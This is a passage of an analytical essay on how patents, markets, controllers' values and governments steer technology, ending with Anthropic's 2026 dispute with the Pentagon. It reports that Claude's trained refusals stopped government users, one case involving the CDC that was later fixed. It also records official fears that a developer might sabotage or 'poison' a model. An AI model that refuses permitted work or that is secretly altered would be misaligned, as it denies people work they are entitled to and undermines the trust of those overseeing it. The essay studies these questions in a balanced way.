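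Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject the traditional account that the Wrights' lawsuits left American aviation so far behind that its pilots had to fly European aircraft in the war. They argue that officials invented the hold-up so that the government, by far the largest buyer of aircraft, could get patents cheaply. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, their evidence is that aircraft production, patenting and investment were all growing before 1917. In *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they add that the Wrights never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing after they beat him in court, and that the patent pool cut the Wright royalty to 1 per cent in the same year that Congress treated 5 per cent as fair for patents owned by enemies.

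Matt Levy, then a patent lawyer at a technology trade association, replied in *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (Patent Progress, 2015). Levy found a *New York Times* report of the $10,000 demand, for which Katznelson and Howells had suggested the only evidence was government letters. The company's president said openly, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes." Levy also found a 1914 newspaper that described American aviation as "dormant" since the court ruling.

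Levy's evidence shows that the threat was real and that small manufacturers were worried. It does not show that patents caused America's weakness in the air, because the $10,000 demand came only months before the pool. Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020) points to other causes, including the Army's neglect of aviation before the war and American factories' struggle to build European aircraft even when they had licences. Mowery's *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (2015) found little evidence that patents had much influence on the long-run pace of innovation in commercial aircraft. Many improvements came from government-funded research. The Wright patent evidently moved money between companies, but its clearest effect on aircraft design was Curtiss's awkward aileron.

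### CRISPR licences that forbid some uses

The Wrights and their successors wanted to be paid, but the Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts, has used patents to rule out applications it considers harmful. CRISPR-Cas9 is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the institute holds important American patents on using it in plant, animal and human cells. The University of California has contested these patents for years.

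In September 2016 the Broad licensed the tool to Monsanto for agriculture, with three bans. Monsanto could not use the tool to make gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. Monsanto also could not use it to produce plants with sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year, or to develop commercial tobacco products. The Broad's licences for human medicine forbid changes to embryos that future generations would inherit.

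A ban like this is stronger than an ordinary promise because a licensee that breaks it can lose the licence and become an infringer. A company without a licence would be infringing anyway. In principle, the owner of a tool that everyone in a field needs can therefore block a use until the patent expires, which for the Broad's first patents will be in about 2033.

The bans may not have changed much. Monsanto had publicly promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, so the Broad was forbidding something its licensee had already given up. University scientists can use CRISPR for non-commercial research without negotiating a licence, and in 2018 a team at Imperial College London used a CRISPR gene drive to wipe out caged populations of mosquitoes. That same year He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had no licence that could be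 revoked, and a Chinese criminal court punished him.

The Broad's choice of licensee may have mattered more. It gave one company, Editas Medicine, exclusive rights to use the patents for human therapies, which could have delayed work on most diseases until Editas chose to pursue them. To prevent this, the Broad kept the right to license other companies, after two years, to work on genes that Editas was not pursuing. A patent owner can thus use a license to keep neglected uses open to other companies, although one of them still has to want to do the work.

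### How governments override patent holders

A patent owner can enforce its bans and prices only as long as the government does not intervene. American law gives the government three ways to override a patent owner, and the government has used them mostly for defence.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets a defence agency have the patent office keep an application secret if publication would harm national security. The office cannot grant the patent while the order lasts, and an inventor who publishes the invention can go to prison. About 6,000 such orders were in force in 2022. In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained one for a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but the government withdrew it within months after protests. Inventors can claim compensation, but they have to prove their loss without a patent or a market as evidence.

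In 1946 Congress banned patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and revoked existing ones in return for compensation. A 1954 law kept the ban but opened civilian nuclear power to ordinary patents. Because the ban does not extend to inventions that have other uses, a similar ban for AI would cover a method of guiding a particular warhead but not a general model that can plan an attack and also schedule a hospital's operating theatres.

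The federal government's broadest power over American patents is to use any of them, directly or through contractors, without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. Congress extended this protection to contractors in 1918, a year after the aircraft pool. The threat of such use can be enough to lower a price. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, suggested that the government might buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents. A patent would not let an AI company stop the American military from using its methods.

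These powers cover much less of what an AI company keeps secret. If a lab never files a patent application, the patent office has nothing to suppress. The right to use a patented training method does not oblige anyone to hand over a model's weights or explain how the model was made, so officials who want either need a contract or some other legal power.

### When a patent steers development, and whether AI fits

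The Broad could attempt to steer gene editing because companies could not easily avoid its patents and would have to sell their seeds and drugs openly, where infringement is visible. It also wanted something other than the highest royalty. Owners who want only money can still change a technology's direction by accident if they are large firms dealing with small ones and cannot tell what a small firm's idea is worth, as in Galasso and Schankerman's model. In either case, the patent has to last longer than rivals need to find another method, and the government has to refrain from intervening.

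AI meets the conditions for accidental blocking quite well. It is a complex technology with many patent owners, some of them huge, and thousands of start-ups build on it. In computing, where those conditions also hold, striking down patents led to far more follow-on work. If Google or IBM began demanding royalties from small AI firms, some useful products would probably never appear.

Deliberately steering AI with patents looks much harder. A patent holder usually cannot see how a rival trained its model, and American courts reject patents that merely apply known methods to a new field. No leading AI company is known to have used a patent to forbid a particular use. Patents on drugs that AI helps to discover would be easier to enforce, since a patent holder can analyse a rival's pill. But Galasso and Schankerman found no sign that patents held back later inventors in the drug field.

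Celera is a closer precedent for a frontier lab than either the Wrights or the Broad. A company that offers its model only through its own service can make every customer accept its terms first, and unlike a patent holder, it can watch what customers do. Customers may pay for access even if the company's lead is short. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said that drug companies subscribed although they knew the data would be public within two years, because "They didn't want to wait for it." Williams could not rule out that each extra year of Celera's control set knowledge back by a full year, which scientists never made up. If the same were true of AI, a lab with a three-month lead could delay a use it disliked by about three months, and could stop it only by keeping the lead.

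## How buyers, rivals and controllers' values decide which uses come first

A lab loses revenue when it refuses a use that buyers would pay for, or when it spends its computing power on something few people can afford. How much it loses by following its own values therefore depends on what buyers want and what rivals will sell them.

### Why research follows money

The theory of directed technical change explains why innovation goes into some uses and not others. It starts from an inventor who could improve either of two technologies and picks the one that pays more. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, sets out a version in which the inventor sells machines to firms whose workers make some product with them. If profit margins and the cost of raw materials are the same everywhere, the reward for inventing is proportional to

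p^(1/β) × L

where p is the price of the product, L is the number of workers who would use the machines, and β is labour's share of the product's value. If β is a half, twice as many users double the reward, and a doubled price quadruples it. By this logic an AI lab should begin with work that many highly paid people do, such as computer programming.

Price and market size can have opposite effects on research. When more people use a technology, they make more of its product, which lowers the price. Research still favours the larger market if buyers readily switch between that product and the alternative. Otherwise, it favours the product that has become scarce. After the Dust Bowl ruined soils in the American Midwest in the 1930s, for example, agricultural innovation shifted towards the crops that had suffered most.

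### New drugs for an ageing generation

It is hard to show that large markets attract research, because good products also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this by using the American baby boom, which enlarged the market for young people's drugs and later for middle-aged people's drugs, regardless of what scientists were discovering. They divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held those spending patterns fixed, let only the size and income of the age groups change, and compared the resulting market sizes with drug approvals from 1970 to 2000.

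When the potential market for a drug category grew by 1 per cent, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4 per cent, and the number with an active ingredient new to the United States rose by 4 to 6 per cent. These responses look implausibly large because the measure of potential market size counted only people and their incomes. Other data suggested that actual sales grew by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent of potential growth, so new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales. Companies also seemed to anticipate demand, starting research 10 to 20 years before the market grew.

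The model behind these estimates has a harsher implication for small markets. The rate at which new drugs appear for a disease is

max(aY − r, 0)

where Y is the total income of the people who need the drug, r is the interest rate, and a combines the productivity of research, the profit margin and the share of income that patients spend. If aY is less than r, nobody does any research at all. Acemoglu and Linn mention malaria, whose victims mostly cannot pay much, as the standard example of a neglected disease. Later work that Acemoglu cites found that medical research worldwide responds to the diseases of rich countries but not to those of poor ones.

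Unlike a pill for high blood pressure, which does nothing for malaria, an AI model trained for office workers can also help a malaria researcher, at little extra cost to its developer. Demand from offices therefore holds back other uses less than the drug evidence might suggest. It probably has more influence over the work that follows general training, such as collecting specialised data, connecting the model to customers' equipment and getting regulators' approval.

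### The case that markets choose badly

Acemoglu accepts that companies are better than governments at inventing things, but he objects that companies favour products with high margins and ignore harm to anyone who is not a customer. In American health care, he estimates that companies specialising in treatment charge 170 per cent above cost, compared with 46 per cent for companies in prevention. Yet a dollar spent on new preventive technology buys about 60 per cent more healthy life than a dollar spent on new treatment technology. He calls the margin estimates only suggestive, since large companies often do both.

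For industrial automation he calculates how far the market goes wrong. Workers who lose a job typically end up earning about 15 per cent less, a loss that their former employer has no reason to count. Averaged over the effects of automation, this comes to a hidden cost, τ, of 0.07. If margins are equal, the best ratio of automation technology to other technology, divided by the ratio that the market produces, is

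(1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here σ measures how easily one kind of input replaces the other, and δ measures how much past research in a field helps later research in the same field. Acemoglu estimates σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23. These values make the exponent about 2.8 and the answer 0.82, so the best ratio is 18 per cent below the market's. A small hidden cost has a large effect because inventors respond strongly to profit and each advance makes the next one in the same field easier.

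The resulting loss to society is much smaller, about 1 per cent of consumption, and falls to 0.2 per cent if only half of workers suffer the drop in pay. The estimates also come from patents filed between 1986 and 2015, before language models. They are stronger evidence that profit can influence how a technology develops than of how much it is influencing AI now.

Acemoglu also has objections that he does not try to measure. He argues that AI researchers win admiration for matching human performance, which draws them towards replacing people instead of building tools for people to use. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go much further and blame the pursuit of economic growth itself. They propose treating AI as a commons and putting tools ahead of autonomous agents.

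### Steering, and the reply that planners do worse

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when society should push inventors towards technology that raises wages. If governments could move money between people at no cost, they should let firms develop whatever produces the most and then share out the proceeds. In practice, some money is lost in redistribution, so it can be worth accepting a slightly less productive technology that raises poorer workers' pay. As machines devalue labour, the case for steering gets stronger at first. Past a certain point, wages matter too little to be worth protecting, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering should then aim more at human well-being than at productivity.

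Governments could steer AI with taxes and subsidies, but Korinek and Stiglitz argue in their 2021 version of the paper that many entrepreneurs want to do good and could guide it themselves if they understood how their products affect incomes. A founder with a majority of the votes is unusually well placed to do this.

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that anyone can redirect technology as Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose in *Power and Progress*. In his *Book review* on Noahpinion, he says nobody can tell, before an invention exists, whether it will replace workers. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists, but demand for radiologists boomed. Acemoglu's research found that industrial robots reduced employment, but Smith lists six later studies that mostly found the opposite. He also found no case in the book of a government or union pushing a company towards a technology that was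 better for workers. He would rather subsidise wages and tax capital after the fact.

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the American think tank Economic Innovation Group, adds that a disappointing technology may lead to a valuable one. Automatic telephone switches put many operators out of work in the 1930s, and some never recovered their earnings, but the same line of development led to modern telecommunications. The essay also warns that large AI companies, which know far more than their regulators, would end up writing the rules to suit themselves. In the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey contrasts the centrally controlled Soviet computing centre at Zelenograd with Silicon Valley and argues that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things.

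These objections are strong when an official tries to predict how an AI product will affect jobs, but weaker when the goal is easy to identify. In two cases Acemoglu cites, higher fuel taxes led carmakers to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology, and American policies that enlarged the market for certain vaccines made clinical trials of them about two and a half times as likely. Both policies changed how much a successful product would earn, so officials did not have to choose the winning engine or vaccine.

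Frey's argument also counts against private controllers. The five or six people who decide what the leading labs work on can misjudge a technology as badly as a ministry can. A founder whom shareholders cannot remove has less reason to notice such a mistake.

### A lab with two possible uses

An invented example shows how values and revenue interact. For each unit of computing power, a lab can earn 12 from office automation, which is worth 15 to society, or 2 from work on a malaria drug, which is worth 40. A controller who cares only about revenue chooses the offices. Now suppose the controller adds w times the social value to the revenue. The drug wins when

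2 + 40w > 12 + 15w

which means when w is greater than 0.4. Any controller with a lower w makes the same choice as someone who cares about nothing but money, so a sincere but modest concern for malaria patients changes nothing.

A higher w does not settle the matter either, because the lab has to pay for its computers. If it needs to average 9 in revenue per unit to survive, and gives a fraction x of its computing power to the drug, then

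12(1 − x) + 2x ≥ 9

and x can be at most 0.3. A controller with a w of 0.5 and one with a w of 50 both stop at 30 per cent. Even so, average social value rises from 15 to 22.5. The limit moves when circumstances change:

| Circumstances | Most computing power the drug can get |
|---|---|
| Original example | 30% |
| Rivals force the price of office automation down from 12 to 10 | 12.5% |
| A donor's payments raise the drug's revenue from 2 to 6 | 50% |
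| Profits from another business cut the required average from 9 to 6 | 60% |

Competition thus leaves a well-meaning controller less money to spend, but it also makes the neglected use more attractive. If rivals would automate the same offices anyway, society loses almost nothing when this lab stops doing so, and the controller compares only 12 with 2 + 40w. The controller then chooses the drug whenever w is above 0.25.

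The example simplifies by assuming that every unit of computing power earns the same. In practice, a lab first serves the office customers who will pay the most and earns less from each further one, so a controller with a fairly low w might still give the last few per cent of its computing power to malaria.

### How much one executive changes

Nobody can observe w directly, but economists have tried to measure how much difference the person in charge makes. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers who moved from one company to another. The method treats a company's policy, such as its research spending, as the sum of several parts:

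policy = company effect + year effect + manager effect + other influences

Bertrand and Schoar found that managers mattered for a wide range of decisions on investment, finance and organisation, and concluded that managers have distinct styles. A manager has a positive effect on research spending, for example, if that spending tends to rise wherever the manager goes.

Twenty years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate the study and got generally weaker results. They then assigned managers' periods of employment at random, so that no manager's style could explain the results, and got results about as strong as those from the real data. The method evidently finds styles even where none exist, which seriously undermines it.

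*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that company policies changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to those policies. They changed a great deal after other departures, especially where the board probably had many candidates to choose from. The most likely explanation is that boards decide they want a different policy and then look for someone to carry it out. If so, much of the influence people credit to chief executives belongs to whoever appoints them, which at OpenAI is the foundation and at Anthropic is mostly the trust.

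Chief executives may still have some personal influence over their companies' choices. Schoar and Zuo found that those who began their careers in a recession invest less in equipment and research, with about the same return on assets. Starting in a recession depends partly on birth year, which executives don't choose, so the experience itself may have made them invest less, although cautious companies may also be more likely to hire them.

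Almost all of these executives could be dismissed, whereas Zuckerberg and Musk cannot be outvoted. The studies also measure how much a company invests or borrows, and provide little evidence about which products it develops. They are a good reason to doubt stories about visionary managers in general, but they don't show how much a founder who can't be removed can steer a lab. Zuckerberg's years of losses on virtual reality are more direct evidence that such a founder can strongly influence what a company develops.

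### What five leaders say AI is for

In September 2024 Sam Altman promised prosperity for everyone in a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*. A month later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about ten times as long, Dario Amodei imagined AI defeating most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two and finds that they share a structure despite their different styles: AGI is coming, it will transform civilisation, and firms like the author's are needed to make it go well. Barkett infers that this vision comes at least partly from the men's positions, and less from their personalities. Two essays are not enough to prove that, but if it is true, replacing one chief executive with another would change the vision less than one might expect.

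The other three leaders have stated aims that differ more. The table sets all five beside the main uses of their companies' AI.

| Leader | What he says AI is for | Main uses and sources of income |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Curing disease, reducing poverty, strengthening democracy | Software development and other work for businesses |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Shared prosperity and scientific progress | A general chatbot, coding tools and business services |
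| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Scientific discovery, especially in medicine | Search, office software, phones and cloud services |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Understanding the universe | A chatbot tied to the social network X, image generation and computer rental |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Personal superintelligence" that serves each person's own goals | Choosing posts and advertisements, and a chatbot |

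OpenAI and academic economists published a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in September 2025, which found that 73 per cent of messages had nothing to do with work by June 2025. Practical advice, information and writing accounted for nearly four fifths of the total, and programming for about 4 per cent. By contrast, in Anthropic's figures from September 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 per cent of conversations in its Claude app and 44 per cent of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to the model. Science accounted for about 7 per cent of the app's conversations.

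OpenAI and Anthropic had similar technology but ended up with different uses for it. Their controllers' values may explain the difference, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to seek business customers whatever its founders believed, because OpenAI had already won most of the consumer market.

Advertising raises the same difficulty. Altman said in 2024 that he regarded it as a last resort, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic's founders have promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. That promise costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, while most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The companies' different policies may therefore reflect their different customers, whether or not their values also differ.

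Meta and Google are better tests, because advertising profits free them from the survival limit in the example. Meta spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and Zuckerberg could have directed its AI almost anywhere. Its most profitable use of AI has been to improve its existing advertising business. Google has funded more science, but Hassabis runs a division of a company that Larry Page and Sergey Brin control, and Google's Gemini models are used mostly in its ordinary products. Musk's company, founded in 2023 to understand the universe, was selling flirtatious animated companions by July 2025. SpaceX now rents computers to Anthropic, whose customers decide what the computers are used for.

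Message counts can mislead, because one conversation that helps find a drug may matter more than a million about recipes. Much of a lab's spending also serves no particular use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and only about $2 billion to running models for users. Amodei could say that Anthropic is building general capability first, paid for by programmers, and will apply it to disease later. Present usage cannot refute that plan, but the uses now bringing in money, data and customers are mostly those that the theory of directed technical change would predict, and only occasionally those in the essays.

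### Anthropic's safety promise

Anthropic is the clearest case of rivals changing what a lab's leaders were willing to promise. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their dangers, regardless of what other companies did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Under the new version, the company would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and safety goals, and separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

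Anthropic had raised $30 billion that same month, so it was nowhere near the survival limit in the example, and lack of money does not explain the change. Kaplan argued that if rivals carry on, the dangerous systems arrive anyway, and a lab that has stopped learns less about how to make them safe. On that view, competition had made a pause both more damaging to the lab and less valuable to society, so even a controller with a very high w would abandon the promise.

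The argument is reasonable but also convenient for a company that was growing fast, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. The founders knew about competition when they made the promise in 2023. However, Anthropic did not give way on everything. In the same week, it was refusing the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on military use.

The new condition leaves much to the leaders' judgment. Anthropic led OpenAI and Google on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, which might count as leading the race, but nobody outside those two companies knew what they had not yet released. If Anthropic decided to wait, the delay would shrink the lead that allowed it to wait, and under its policy it could resume as soon as a rival caught up.

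## Who decides whether AI is used for war

Anthropic turned down the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause training. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Anthropic's leaders were free to refuse, but the government tried to make the refusal very expensive for the company and bought from other labs instead.

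### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company had already received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it supplied national security agencies with separate models called Claude Gov.

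The terms for these agencies were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov to do, and the monitoring software recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read.

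In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its exclusions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a problem that better models might one day solve.

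On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI. A raid six days earlier, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was also straining the Pentagon's relations with Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the raid. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the technology's use there. Officials said the episode made them doubt that Claude would keep working when they needed it.

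Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

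### The government's response

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which are both defence contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order this.

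The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Just Security, a legal website, found no public record of the Pentagon designating a company under the older law, and thought it unprecedented to designate an American-owned one. The reasons came from a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, an under secretary, which cited Anthropic's contract terms, its questions about a military operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

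The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of the contract in dispute.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under the newer law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

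| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, first enacted in the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for the threat | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar a supplier from its information technology contracts and subcontracts |
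| Winner | Anthropic, on 27 August | The Pentagon, on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin read the older law as a defence against hidden attacks, such as malicious code. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and argued for them for months, and she did not think that doing so could make it an adversary.

Lin also found little evidence of danger. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's opaque model.

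That left only the government's distrust, which Lin traced mainly to Anthropic's public criticism. She ruled that officials had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment and had wrongly denied the company a hearing before acting. Her decision covered Trump's instruction to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on commerce, and the designation under the older law. But it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

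The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The United States was then fighting Iran. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military supplies during a war.

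The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in its final decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the product to deny a function, even if its motives are good.

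Lin had relied on Anthropic's inability to alter an installed model, but Katsas considered the next one. At the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". This is the strongest part of the majority's reasoning, because a military that needs a new model every few months does depend on how the developer trains it.

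The evidence that Claude would fail soldiers was weaker. The only refusal that Lin's ruling describes in detail involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, by contrast, were contract terms.

Both judgments can stand because they apply different definitions of a supply-chain risk. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but do not let it punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. Other agencies may also use Claude.

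The two courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority thought they excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, a refusal the First Amendment does not protect. Michael's email supports Lin's account, since few officials would hurry to sign a contract with a company they believed might sabotage them. But it also fits the majority's account if the Pentagon only wanted the term Anthropic had refused.

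Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and so should mean something similarly deceptive. In her view, Congress had not been thinking of a contractor that honestly enforces published restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This warning is hard to dismiss because any AI developer that trains a model to refuse something meets the majority's definition. The Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority readily accepted his judgment on both.

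On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

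### Elected officials and unelected suppliers

The argument for letting the Pentagon decide begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. If every supplier set its own moral rules for the use of its products, commanders would have to know which company's rules applied to which part of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor taking on essential military work and then keeping control over lawful uses.

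As an example of what this might involve, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon phone them for permission if it ever needed an exception to one of the two limits. No general could rely on such a call during a missile attack.

Anthropic's side can accept nearly all of this. Amodei said publicly that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. If a supplier refuses to sell for one purpose, the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or change the law. People who know a machine's defects are also well placed to say what it cannot safely do, and they will speak up less often if the customer can ruin them for it.

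"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it seems, because the government has great influence over what is lawful. American law does not ban autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. Agencies can buy Americans' location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, and AI makes it practical to combine these records on a huge scale.

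Just Security proposes a useful test, under which judges should defer to the military when it chooses tools for its own systems, but not when it uses a security law to pressure third parties. By that test, the Pentagon was entitled to stop using Claude but not to try to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the economy. The hard cases are in between, such as when a contractor uses Claude to write software for a fighter jet. The Pentagon has a real interest in what goes into the jet, and its lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing rules gave it too little control over subcontractors.

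### Rivals take the work

Three rivals already had Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, OpenAI since June 2025 and Google and xAI since July. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. That month, xAI reportedly agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. It also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances. In March, after public criticism, it added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans.

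These terms sound close to the ones that the Pentagon had just rejected. But OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the government's own rules and could weaken if those rules changed, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". However, OpenAI's control over its own cloud may give it more practical power than Anthropic had, because Anthropic handed over models that it could no longer observe.

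Replacing Claude took months even with willing suppliers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were already deploying leading models tuned for military use and expected to finish the move by October, which would bring its total length to about seven months. Anthropic's refusal gave its competitors that work, along with the experience and contacts it brings.

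### Google's return to military work

Google changed its policy on military AI without a change in ownership. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone video. After the work became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google said in June that it would let the contract expire. Days later it published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms.

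Larry Page and Sergey Brin held most of the votes throughout, so the employees had won without any formal power. Their victory cost Google fairly little, since the Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to the company. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. It cited its principles, but admitted that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications and might well have lost anyway.

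Project Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir became its main software supplier, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. The military still got the system, though Google's withdrawal changed which company built it and perhaps how soon it worked well.

Google had never ruled out all defence work, and it gradually took on more. In 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that global competition for AI leadership had grown and that democracies should lead.

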